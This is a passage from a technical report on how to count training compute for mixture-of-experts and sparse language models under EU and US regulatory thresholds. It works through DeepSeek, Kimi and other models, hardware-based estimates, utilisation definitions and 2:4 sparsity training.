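Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate of compute, to catch mistakes. This check is useful for mixture-of-experts models, because a developer who mistakenly used total parameters would get an architecture-based estimate far above the hardware-based one. The researchers then combine the two estimates with a harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average is. For example, estimates of 0.8 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25 have an ordinary average of 1.05 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, but a harmonic mean of 0.99 × 10^25, just below it. When two estimates are far apart, it is better to find out why than to average them. The researchers also want developers to keep records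 of parameter counts and activation patterns, which a regulator would need to check how many experts process each token.

### The US control on model weights

The US came closest to a technical definition of a training operation in an export control that it never enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091, which required a licence to export the parameters of unpublished models trained with 10^26 or more operations.

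The technical notes to 4E091 define operations as the mathematical operations used for pre-training and any later training. Developers had to count those required for all steps of the process, "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". The notes then work through the simplest possible example:

1. A model has a single layer that connects every one of its I inputs to every one of its O outputs, so it has N = I × O parameters.
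2. The forward pass takes N multiply-accumulates for each training example, which makes 2N operations.
3. The backward pass takes twice as many, or 4N operations.
4. Training on D examples therefore takes 6 × N × D operations.

The example doesn't cover the difficult cases, because its layer has no experts and uses every parameter every time. The notes don't mention sparsity or active parameters anywhere else.

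The phrase about implementation and hardware suggests a dense-equivalent count, which includes multiplications by zero. Whether a chip skips these multiplications depends on the hardware, so a developer would count them either way. A developer would leave out an idle expert's operations, because the model's design skips them on every chip and they aren't "required" for processing the token. Recomputation would probably be left out too, because developers use it when the hardware has too little memory.

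A developer could object that a multiplication by zero isn't required either, since the result is the same without it. The phrase may have had a narrower purpose, such as preventing developers from claiming a lower total because their chips were inefficient. The same agency had included an explicit rule for sparse matrices in its chip controls since 2022, so it knew zeros could affect a count, but it didn't include one in 4E091. The notes don't settle which reading is right.

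The next table applies the three approaches to the example run, again assuming that all the zeros are in the parameters.

| Approach | Total on ordinary chips | Total on chips that skip zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Operations performed (European Commission) | 1.6 × 10^25 | 0.8 × 10^25 |
| Operations on non-zero parameters (Erben and colleagues) | 0.8 × 10^25 | 0.8 × 10^25 |
| Operations required regardless of hardware (4E091, on the dense-equivalent reading) | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |

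The 4E091 control also exempted any model trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best published model, so the exemption depended partly on capability. An efficient mixture-of-experts design such as DeepSeek-V3's could have set that benchmark. The comparison would have been fair only if developers counted operations the same way for both models, so the missing rule on experts mattered here too.

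Developers no longer have to interpret these notes. The rule on remote access removed the control on model weights from the published regulations on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. That rule also rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security confirms it had never enforced, and replaced the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips with requirements for particular countries.

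### The executive order and state laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order didn't mention sparsity or active parameters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* says it measures compute in the standard way, by adding up successive stages of training.

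The order also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. It did not specify whether to use dense or sparse peaks. At 16 bits, a cluster would have needed about 101,000 H100s to reach that threshold using the dense figure, or about 50,500 using the sparse one.

California's SB 53 kept the order's main wording. It defines a frontier model as one trained using "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition covers integer operations, so it avoids the AI Act's possible gap for whole-number arithmetic. It has no rule for idle experts or skipped zeros. As in the AI Act, the best textual argument for excluding them from the count is the word "using".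 California could add a rule without waiting for a court case, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 referred to "computational operations", with integer and floating-point operations as examples. Its main definition covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. A cost test supports counting only executed operations, because developers pay for chip time and an idle expert uses almost none. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

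### How the texts compare

| Text | Idle experts | Skipped zeros | Precision | Recomputation | Error margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | No rule; "used" suggests leaving them out | No rule; "used" suggests leaving them out | Floating-point only, no weighting | No rule | None |
| European Commission guidelines | No specific rule; left out as operations not performed | No specific rule; left out if the chip skips them | All floating-point precisions equal | Left out | 30% of the reported figure |
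| Frontier Model Forum | No rule | No rule | All equal, including integers | Left out | 5% for deliberate approximations |
| Erben and colleagues (advice) | Left out | Left out if the parameter is zero | All equal, apart from the BitNet suggestion | Left out in effect, because utilisation covers only the model's own operations | Recommended, without a figure |
| 4E091 (removed in November 2026) | No specific rule; probably left out | No specific rule; probably included | No weighting | No specific rule; probably left out | None |
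| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) and SB 53 | No rule; "using" suggests leaving them out | No rule; "using" suggests leaving them out | Integer and floating-point, no weighting | No rule | None |

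## Counting a mixture-of-experts training run from its architecture

A developer can estimate training compute without hardware records, using the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and a few dimensions of the network. For a mixture-of-experts model, using the wrong parameter count can make the estimate more than ten times too high.

### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention relates a token to the tokens before it, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single large feed-forward network with many small ones, called experts. Attention is not split into experts, so every token uses all the attention parameters.

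DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The first three have an ordinary feed-forward network, and the other 58 have 257 experts each. One of these is a shared expert, which processes every token. The other 256 are routed experts, and each token goes to eight of them:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector by one stored vector for each routed expert, which gives 256 scores.
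2. It adds a small correction to each score to steer tokens away from overloaded experts, and picks the eight highest.
3. The shared expert and the eight chosen experts each process the token.
4. The layer weights the eight outputs using the uncorrected scores, then adds them to the shared expert's output and the original vector.

The other 248 experts perform no computation for that token. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists the size of each component, which is enough to calculate both parameter counts.

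| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | Parameters stored (billions) | Parameters multiplied for one token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Ordinary feed-forward networks | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Shared experts | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Routed experts | 653.9 | 20.4 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Output matrix | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Input embedding | 0.9 | 0 |
| Total | 671.0 | 36.6 |

These counts match DeepSeek's published figures of 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters. The input embedding is a table with one vector for each vocabulary entry. The model looks up a token's vector without multiplying anything, so the embedding adds to the stored parameters but not to the operations. The output matrix is the same size, but the model multiplies by all of it to predict the next token.

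### Six operations per active parameter

In the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, the six comes from what happens to a single parameter, w, when the model trains on one token:

- In the forward pass, the chip multiplies w by an input x and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations.
- In the backward pass, a correction signal g arrives from the layer above. The chip multiplies g by w and adds the product to the signal for the layer below, which takes two more operations.
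- The chip also multiplies g by x and adds the product to a record of how w should change, which takes the last two.

An idle expert performs none of these steps, so the formula must use only the active parameters. The European Commission gives the formula only for dense models, but using active parameters follows from its instruction to count operations performed. Developers also count this way. For example, *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, treats a fixed number of active parameters as a fixed number of operations.

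Every expert trained during the run counts toward the total, but only for the tokens it processed. If the router spreads DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens evenly, each routed expert processes one in 32 of them, or about 460 billion. Multiplying each expert's 44 million parameters by 6 and by 460 billion, then adding up all 14,848 routed experts, gives 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Multiplying the 20.4 billion routed-expert parameters active for each token by 6 and by all 14.8 trillion tokens gives the same result. An uneven spread wouldn't change the sum, because each token still goes to eight experts. Some other models drop tokens when an expert is full, and for those the formula slightly overcounts operations.

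The optimiser, which turns the recorded changes into new parameter values, operates on all the parameters, but it runs once per batch instead of once per token. DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro uses Muon, an optimiser that needs unusually many operations because it puts each matrix through ten rounds of multiplication at every update. Muon still adds only about 1% to the total operation count, because V4-Pro's batches contain up to 94.4 million tokens.

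### The count for DeepSeek-V3

With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

With total parameters, it gives:

6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion = 6.0 × 10^25 operations

The second figure is the compute for a dense model with 671 billion parameters, which DeepSeek did not train. It is 18 times the first figure, and the EU threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations lies between the two.

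The first figure is a little low because it omits an extra module that DeepSeek-V3 used in training to predict one more token ahead. The published parameter counts leave this module out, and DeepSeek can discard it after training. However, training the module also trains the main model, and in DeepSeek's tests the module improved results on most benchmarks, so its operations belong in a count of compute that contributed to capabilities.

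If the module's main block is built like the model's other mixture-of-experts layers, it multiplies about 0.7 billion parameters per token. The module also uses the model's output matrix a second time, which adds another 0.9 billion. An operation count has to include this matrix each time the model uses it, even though it is stored only once. The whole module adds about 4% to the operation count.

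### The attention term

The formula also leaves out the part of attention that involves no parameters. The model compares each token's vector with those of earlier tokens to get scores, then weights a second set of vectors by those scores and adds them up. Both steps multiply activations by activations, and the number of operations grows with the length of the text.

Attention does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. For a model with L layers and H heads, the training operations per token are:

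6 × L × H × (k + v) × s/2

Here k and v are the lengths of the vectors used in the two steps, and s is the length of the training sequence. The formula divides by two because a token attends only to earlier tokens, which on average make up half the sequence.

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and 128 heads, with k = 192 and v = 128, and it trained mostly on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Attention therefore takes 31 billion operations per token, which adds 14% to the 222 billion for the active parameters. Counting comparisons with later tokens as well would double this to 28%. The model gives later tokens a weight of zero, and efficient software skips most of that work, so this is another case where the total depends on whether skipped zeros are counted.

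The forward part of the formula reproduces a figure in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* paper, if K2's vectors are as long as DeepSeek-V3's. The paper reports that doubling the model's heads from 64 to 128 would raise the operations for generating a token by 83% when the text is 128,000 tokens long.

In DeepSeek-V3, attention takes as many operations as the active parameters when the text is about 30,000 tokens long. After the main run, DeepSeek extended the model to longer texts in two short phases, at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. These phases used less than 1% as many tokens as the main run but added about 3% to the operations, because at 128,000 tokens attention takes over four times as many operations as the active parameters.

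| Part of the run | Operations |
|---|---|
| Active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.29 × 10^24 |
| Attention at 4,096 tokens | 0.45 × 10^24 |
| Extra prediction module | 0.14 × 10^24 |
| Extension to longer texts | 0.11 × 10^24 |
| Total | 3.99 × 10^24 |

The fuller count is about a fifth higher than the simple one. This difference is within the Commission's 30% margin, but well over the 5% that the Frontier Model Forum allows for deliberate approximations.

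### Sparse attention

Newer models avoid comparing every token with every earlier one, so the formula for dense attention overstates their compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models in which about half the layers pool every four tokens into one entry, and each token then attends to a limited number of these entries. Most of the other layers pool every 128 tokens into one entry, and each token attends to all of these entries. In a million-token sequence, each token in the smaller V4-Flash attends to 640 entries in the first kind of layer and about 7,900 in the second, according to AMD's guide to training the model on its chips.

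Choosing which entries to read also takes operations. A component called an indexer scores every pooled entry, and there are about 250,000 of these at a million tokens. At that length, based on the dimensions DeepSeek gives, the indexer performs about 50 times as many operations as the attention it selects entries for. Its operations use 4-bit numbers and need few hardware resources, but the EU guidelines count all floating-point precisions equally.

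DeepSeek's efficiency figures can't be used directly in a legal count because the company measures them in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", which gives operations at other precisions a different weight. It reports in this unit that V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per generated token as an earlier model at a context length of a million tokens.

The attention term also depends on the training schedule. V4-Flash used dense attention for its first trillion tokens, and DeepSeek introduced sparse attention when it lengthened the sequences to 64,000 tokens. Calculating the term accurately therefore requires the number of tokens trained at each sequence length. Tokens in V4 also cannot attend to other documents packed into the same sequence, which lowers the term when documents are short.

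Other designs need their own formulas. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The number of operations per token in those layers doesn't grow with the length of the text, so the formula above applies only to the other 24. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), 38 of the 40 layers use a newer version of compressed sparse attention, and the other two attend only to nearby tokens.

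### Other open models

The next table applies the simple formula, which leaves out attention and extra modules, to models whose developers have published the necessary numbers. The figures for A.X K2, a Korean model, come from the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Operations by active parameters | Operations by total parameters |
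|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 688 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K2 | 32.6 billion | 1.04 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

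All five models are below the EU's 10^25 threshold if their training compute is calculated from active parameters. Using total parameters instead puts all five above it, and V4-Pro also above the 10^26 threshold in US state laws.

Counting only active parameters, the simple formula puts V4-Pro just 3% below the EU threshold, so the terms it leaves out determine whether the model exceeds it. Like V3, V4-Pro has an extra prediction module, which by DeepSeek's dimensions multiplies about 1.8 billion parameters per token. This adds 0.36 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 1.01 × 10^25. Attention adds roughly another 6% if the sequences are 4,096 tokens long, or 17% at 64,000 tokens, and somewhat less where documents are short. The published figures are rounded, which could shift the result by 2 or 3%, but V4-Pro's training compute is very probably above 10^25 even when idle experts are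 left out of the count.

Kimi K3 is larger still, with 104 billion active and 2.8 trillion total parameters, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. The card's specifications don't include the number of training tokens, but the formula can be used to find how many tokens it would take to reach each threshold. K3 would reach 10^25 at 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 at 160 trillion if counted by active parameters, or at 0.6 trillion and 6 trillion if counted by total parameters. If Moonshot used as many tokens as it did for K2, the simple count by active parameters is 9.7 × 10^24, the same as V4-Pro's. With V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens, it would be 2.1 × 10^25.

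### Common mistakes

Using total parameters is the largest error, and an easy one to make because the total is often the headline number. For example, Moonshot AI's announcement *Kimi K3* (2026) calls the model "An Open 3T-Class Model".

Some model names give the active size only roughly. The name *36B-A4B*, from *K2-Horizon* (2026), suggests 4 billion active parameters. The model has 4.67 billion, or about 5.3 billion including the output matrix, which every token uses. A developer who used the 4 in the name would report a total about a quarter too small. The true figure would be 33% above the reported one, outside the Commission's 30% margin.

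Definitions of active parameters also vary between developers. DeepSeek's 37 billion for V3 includes the output matrix, while the figures in *K2-Horizon* and *KITE* (2026) exclude it. The difference is small for large models but can exceed 10% for small ones, where the output matrix makes up more of the count. *KITE* also states that its active counts are "not measured execution costs".

*DeepSeek-V4* counts 6 × h × d operations for processing one token in one expert, where h and d are the dimensions of the expert's matrices. This six could be confused with the six operations per parameter that training takes, but the formula covers only the forward pass. The expert has three matrices with h × d parameters each, and each parameter takes two operations. Training the expert on that token takes three times as many operations, or 18 × h × d.

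#### Leaving out later training

Developers often publish a token count only for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Leaving out post-training makes almost no difference for DeepSeek-V3, because post-training took only 0.2% of the chip time. The omission may matter more for newer models, which go through much more reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores.

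Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, since it needs only a forward pass, and training on the token takes six more. Suppose a developer generates 100 answers of equal length and trains on the best ten. Generating the 100 answers takes 200 operations per active parameter for each token of an answer's length, and training on the ten takes 60. Applying the usual formula to the ten training answers gives 60, less than a quarter of the 260 that the Commission's guidelines would count toward the 10^25 threshold.

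Generating synthetic data before pre-training can also add to the EU total, unless the data are public. Moonshot had a language model rephrase some of K2's training texts. If that model had as many active parameters as K2, generating each token took a third as many operations as training on it once.

#### The formula for frozen parameters

Erben and colleagues' formula for partly frozen models, (2 × active + 4 × total) × tokens, follows from the same three steps as the usual one. A frozen parameter needs only four of the six operations because the chip skips the last step, which records how the parameter should change.

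If someone overlooks that "active" means trainable here and enters DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters, the result is:

(2 × 37 billion + 4 × 671 billion) × 14.8 trillion = 4.1 × 10^25 operations

This is 12 times the correct figure and four times the EU threshold. It is also harder to spot as a mistake than the 6.0 × 10^25 calculated from total parameters, because its calculation appears to account for the idle experts.

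For a mixture-of-experts model with some frozen parameters, the formula's trainable and total parameter counts should both include only parameters that process the token. If nothing is frozen, the two counts are equal and the formula reduces to 6 × active parameters × tokens. The corrected formula can still overcount if a developer freezes all the lowest layers, because no correction signal has to pass through them and each of their parameters takes two operations per token instead of four.

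### Models assembled from trained parts

The formula covers a single training run, so it leaves out the compute used to train parts of the model beforehand. Suppose a developer trains ten dense models with 100 billion parameters each on 16.7 trillion tokens, which takes 10^25 operations per model. The developer then combines them as the experts of one model, with a router that picks two for each token, and trains the result on another 500 billion tokens. If the combined model has about 200 billion active parameters, the formula gives 6 × 10^23 operations for this last stage, far below any frontier threshold.

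The European Commission requires developers to add the compute used to produce the integrated parameters, which brings the total to just over 10^26. Under Erben and colleagues' rule of counting only the largest constituent, the total is 10^25. This is exactly the EU threshold but does not exceed it, so the total would exceed the threshold if the developer also had to add the final stage of training.

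Adding up constituents can also count the same work twice. The developers of the smallest K2-Horizon model trained two specialised versions from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), one for following instructions and one for science and mathematics, and then merged their parameters. Suppose the shared training of such a model took 8 × 10^24 operations and each specialised version took another 0.6 × 10^24. The cumulative total is 9.2 × 10^24. Adding all the operations behind each version would count the shared training twice and give 1.72 × 10^25, wrongly putting the model above the EU threshold.

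Kimi K2.5, the successor to K2, has the same architecture, and *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* puts its pre-training at about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. Counted by active parameters, that pre-training took 2.9 × 10^24 operations. If Moonshot started from K2's trained parameters, K2's compute counts too, and the total is 6.0 × 10^24.

DeepSeek-V4's post-training is harder to classify. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single final model to imitate them on text that the final model generated. DeepSeek calls the specialists "experts", but they are complete models, not parts of a mixture-of-experts layer. The final model learns from their outputs and doesn't take over their parameters, so the Commission's rule on integrated parameters doesn't directly apply. The Commission lets developers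 leave out the training of a larger model when they transfer its knowledge to a smaller one, but these specialists start from the same base model as the final one and are no larger. The guidelines don't specifically address this case, although the specialists' training clearly contributed to what the final model can do.

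## Counting a training run from hardware records

Developers can also estimate training compute from how long their chips ran. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines gives this formula:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak rate of one chip × utilisation

If the number of chips changed during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds up the results. Developers often publish the number of chips and the running time as a single figure in GPU-hours. An idle expert takes up no chip time, so the developer doesn't have to choose between active and total parameters. Most mistakes come from the peak rate and the utilisation.

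### Matching the peak to the utilisation

Utilisation has to be a share of the same peak that the developer enters in the formula. Entering the sparse peak does not change the total if the developer measured utilisation against it, but doubles the total if utilisation refers to the dense peak.

The mismatch is easy to make because people often assume a utilisation figure instead of measuring it. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20–60%, and such figures normally refer to dense peaks.

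The Commission's own examples use dense peaks with an assumed utilisation of 50%. Its Model B, an image generator, took 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s:

200,000 × 3,600 × 300 trillion × 0.5 = 1.1 × 10^23 operations

The previous estimate is barely above the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, and a utilisation of 46% would put it below. Model H, a language model with a billion parameters, took 370,000 GPU-hours to train on H100s. At the dense peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. Using the sparse peak of 1,979 trillion with the same utilisation gives 1.3 × 10^24.

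The assumed 50% utilisation is probably a bigger problem for Model H than the choice of peak. By the parameter formula, a billion-parameter model would need about 108 trillion training tokens to use 6.5 × 10^23 operations, three times the highest number for any other model in the Commission's list. With that highest number, 36 trillion tokens, utilisation would have been about 16%. Either the GPUs ran far below half their peak or some of the GPU-hours were used for other work.

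### DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours

DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes the H800 as similar to the H100 except for slower connections between chips and weaker 64-bit arithmetic, so the H100's 8-bit and 16-bit peaks apply. The next table compares three possible peaks with the 3.3 × 10^24 operations from the parameter formula.

| Peak | Trillions per second | Utilisation that gives 3.3 × 10^24 | Total if utilisation is assumed to be 40% |
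|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit | 989 | 35% | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Dense 8-bit | 1,979 | 17% | 7.6 × 10^24 |
| Sparse 8-bit | 3,958 | 9% | 1.5 × 10^25 |

Using the sparse 8-bit peak with an ordinary-looking utilisation of 40% puts the model above the EU's 10^25 threshold. Sparsity and precision contribute equally to the error. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications at 8 bits, so using the 8-bit peak is legitimate, but only with a utilisation measured against that peak. The figure 1,979 is also the H100's sparse 16-bit peak, so developers should record the precision and mode as well as the number.

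The 35% utilisation figure is slightly low because the simple formula leaves out attention and the extra prediction module. Including them raises the pre-training count to 3.9 × 10^24 operations and the utilisation to 41% of the dense 16-bit peak. Some of the remaining gap comes from communication, because DeepSeek assigned up to 20 of each GPU's 132 processor blocks to moving data between chips, and those blocks did no matrix arithmetic.

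An outside estimate in the LessWrong forum thread *artemium's shortform* used a dense 8-bit peak of 1,400 trillion operations per second, 2.8 million GPU-hours and 40% utilisation. That gives 5.6 × 10^24 operations, about 40% more than the fuller architecture-based count for the whole run. The estimate correctly used a dense peak, but 40% utilisation was too high for 8-bit arithmetic on this run.

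GPU-hours also set an upper limit on the operation count that doesn't depend on assumed utilisation. The chips would have executed 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold, if they had run at their dense 16-bit peak for all 2.788 million GPU-hours of the project. To reach the threshold using 8-bit operations, they would have needed to sustain a little over 50% of their dense 8-bit peak. The count by total parameters, 6.0 × 10^25, is impossible because the chips would have had to run at 157% of even their sparse 8-bit peak throughout pre-training.

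### Three meanings of utilisation

Erben and colleagues define model FLOP utilisation (MFU) as the number of tokens a system processes per second, divided by the number it could process at peak speed. To calculate it, a developer multiplies the measured tokens per second by the operations the model needs per token, then divides by the chips' combined peak rate. An MFU of 40% means the chips do the arithmetic the model needs at 40% of their peak rate.

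Using MFU in the hardware formula makes the calculation circular. The peak cancels out, leaving operations per token multiplied by the number of tokens, which is the architecture-based estimate. The two estimates then agree even if the operations per token are wrong. For DeepSeek-V3, using total parameters instead of active ones would give an impossible MFU of over 600% at 16 bits. But for a model with only twice as many total parameters as active ones, the same mistake would turn an MFU of 30% into 60%, which looks plausible.

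Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts all the operations the chips execute, including any that the developer repeats to save memory. Developers can measure it with the chips' performance counters, which provide a more independent check. Some instead calculate it from the architecture by adding the repeated operations to the MFU calculation, which makes the check circular again.

Monitoring software often reports a third quantity, also called GPU utilisation, which is the share of time during which the chip was running any program. A GPU can be busy 95% of the time and still achieve only 35% of its peak rate, because it spends much of that time moving data. Entering 95% in the formula instead of 35% would make the total 2.7 times too high. The Commission's annex does not define "average percentage of GPU utilisation", but the formula gives the right total only if this figure is a share of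 peak rate.

### Zeros and repeated work in ordinary training

Even a run without deliberate sparsity includes many operations that don't affect the result. Hardware executes most of them, and counting methods differ in which ones they include.

#### Causal masks

A causal mask sets each token's attention weights on later tokens to zero. Simple software calculates a score for every pair of tokens and then overwrites almost half of the scores. Efficient software divides the grid of scores into blocks and skips every block that is fully masked. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens and blocks 128 tokens wide, it computes 528 of the 1,024 blocks, or 52%.

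Erben and colleagues suggest using a FLOP profiler, a program that counts a model's operations, to help with complicated architectures. Profilers usually count from matrix sizes, which don't show whether the software skipped any blocks, so they can nearly double the attention count. How much this matters depends on the model. For Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, Erben and colleagues found that a detailed count exceeded the simple formula's result by only 6%, less than half of what attention adds for DeepSeek-V3.

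#### Padding

Chips process texts in batches, and software may add filler tokens so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. If four texts have 1,000, 600, 300 and 100 tokens, padding them to 1,000 gives 4,000 positions for 2,000 real tokens. The ordinary layers process the filler like any other token, so they execute twice as many operations as the parameter formula gives for the real tokens. In pre-training, developers usually avoid most padding by joining documents end to end. Padding is more common in fine-tuning, where each example is a separate conversation.

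Mixture-of-experts software can also pad the experts' inputs. Some programs give every expert the same number of slots in each batch, set by a capacity factor, and fill empty slots with zeros, which the chip still multiplies. With 1,024 tokens and two of eight experts per token, the router makes 2,048 assignments, an average of 256 per expert. A capacity factor of 1.25 gives each expert 320 slots, so the chip executes operations for 2,560 slots, an excess of 25% in the expert layers. If the router assigns more than 320 tokens to one expert, the software drops the extra ones. Newer programs group tokens by expert without fixed slots and add only a little padding.

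The Commission's guidelines don't mention padding. The hardware performs operations on padding, which is a reason to count them, but they contribute nothing to the model's capabilities because the software leaves padding out of the parameter updates.

#### Frozen and pruned parameters

Freezing parameters reduces the number of operations the chip performs, but programs that count six operations per parameter, or that estimate the backward pass as twice the forward pass, don't account for this reduction.

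Pruning parameters usually saves no computation during training. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary matrix multiplication still multiplies the zeros, so it runs no faster. The same applies to zeros in the activations. With squared ReLU, which squares ReLU's positive outputs, more than 90% of the activations can be zero, and a GPU running ordinary software still multiplies all of them.

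#### Recomputation and restarts

The Commission's guidelines let developers exclude recomputation, which can add many operations to the executed count. Recalculating all the intermediate results takes a second forward pass, which raises the operations per active parameter per token from six to eight. The chips then execute a third more operations than the model needs, so an HFU of 48% corresponds to an MFU of 36%. The difference is smaller when developers recalculate only part of the network, as many do.

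Interrupted runs also repeat work. Erben and colleagues write that a hardware failure occurs about every 30 minutes at the scale of 100,000 GPUs. After a failure, developers reload the last saved copy of the model and process some tokens again. Hardware records include the lost steps, but a count based on the final number of training tokens does not. The effect is usually small. During Llama 3's training, failures every three hours reduced utilisation by an estimated 1%.

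| Operations | Ordinary GPU | 6 × active parameters × tokens | Program that reads matrix sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to later tokens | Mostly skipped by efficient software | Left out, like all attention scores | Often counted in full |
| Filler tokens | Executed | Left out if only real tokens count | Counted |
| Empty expert slots | Executed | Left out | Counted |
| Updates for frozen parameters | Skipped | Counted unless corrected | Depends on how it treats the backward pass |
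| Pruned parameters | Executed unless the sparse mode is on | Counted unless the developer removes them | Counted |
| Zero activations | Executed | Counted | Counted |
| Recomputation | Executed | Left out | Counted only if it records the backward pass |

### Pre-training with 2:4 sparsity

Researchers have begun to use the 2:4 pattern during pre-training, so that the chips actually skip operations. This is harder than using it in a finished model because each training step multiplies by the parameter matrix in the forward pass and by its transpose in the backward pass, and both need the pattern. The best parameters to prune also keep changing as the model learns.

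Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Transformer Pre-training with 2:4 Sparsity*, reported the first measured speedup for whole language models. They divided each matrix into 4×4 blocks and kept two values in every row and every column, so that the pattern works in both directions. The software typically chose again from the 90 possible arrangements every 40 steps. For the multiplication that calculates parameter updates, it pruned the correction signals instead. The researchers made only the feed-forward networks sparse and ran the last sixth of the training steps densely.

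In one study, researchers trained GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured speedups of 1.18 to 1.21 times on models of up to 774 million, using a consumer GPU. A single feed-forward layer ran up to 1.7 times as fast, but the rest of the model ran no faster. The sparse models did about as well as the dense ones on language tests, but their loss, a measure of prediction error, was higher. The gap in loss grew from 0.045 for the smallest model to 0.090 for the largest, which is a reason for caution about larger models.

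An earlier comparison in the same paper is less favourable to sparsity. BERT language models trained with two older 2:4 methods did slightly worse than a dense model with feed-forward networks half as wide, which needs the same number of operations. The model trained with Hu and colleagues' own method did better than the narrower model.

If training ends with dense steps, the finished model is dense and runs no faster in use. *Compression Trinity* (2026) criticizes this and describes an alternative, SLoPe, which keeps the parameters sparse and adds small correction matrices during the last 1% of training.

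Later work made the activations sparse, either along with the weights or instead of them. *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (2025) used squared ReLU in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on 63 billion tokens, and found almost no loss of accuracy. This run only emulated the sparsity, but separate tests of the feed-forward multiplications showed speedups of up to 1.3 times. *ELAS* (2026) combines 2:4 activations with low-rank models, whose large matrices are products of smaller ones.

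Madhyastha and colleagues at Meta trained Llama-style models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on H200s, using the 2:4 pattern for parameters and a format called Venom for activations. Venom discards most columns in each block of a matrix and then applies 2:4 to the remaining four, so 87.5% to 97% of the entries are zero. Multiplications in this format ran about six times as fast as dense ones, compared with up to 1.5 times for ordinary 2:4.

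| Model | Sparse part of the run | Speedup of the whole run | Loss, sparse | Loss, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | First five sixths | 1.18, measured | 2.952 | 2.907 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | First five sixths | 1.21, measured | 2.564 | 2.493 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | First five sixths | Not measured | 2.489 | 2.399 |
| Llama-style, 1 billion | First half | 1.35, estimated | 2.755 | 2.758 |
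| Llama-style, 7 billion | First fifth | 1.39, estimated | 1.866 | 1.863 |

The Meta speedups are estimates from tests of single multiplications, and the estimate for the larger model doesn't fit its published training schedule. The team trained that model with 10,000 sparse steps and 38,000 dense ones. Even if the sparse steps had taken no time, the run would have been 1.26 times as fast as 48,000 dense steps. If each sparse step was 2.2 times as fast as a dense one, as the paper estimates, the whole run would have been 1.13 times as fast. The dense steps were also necessary. When the team trained the smaller model almost entirely with sparse steps, its average over six benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores, fell from 52.7% to 50.8%.

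All these runs were far below any legal threshold. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 63 billion tokens took about 6 × 10^20 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

#### How a sparse run would be counted

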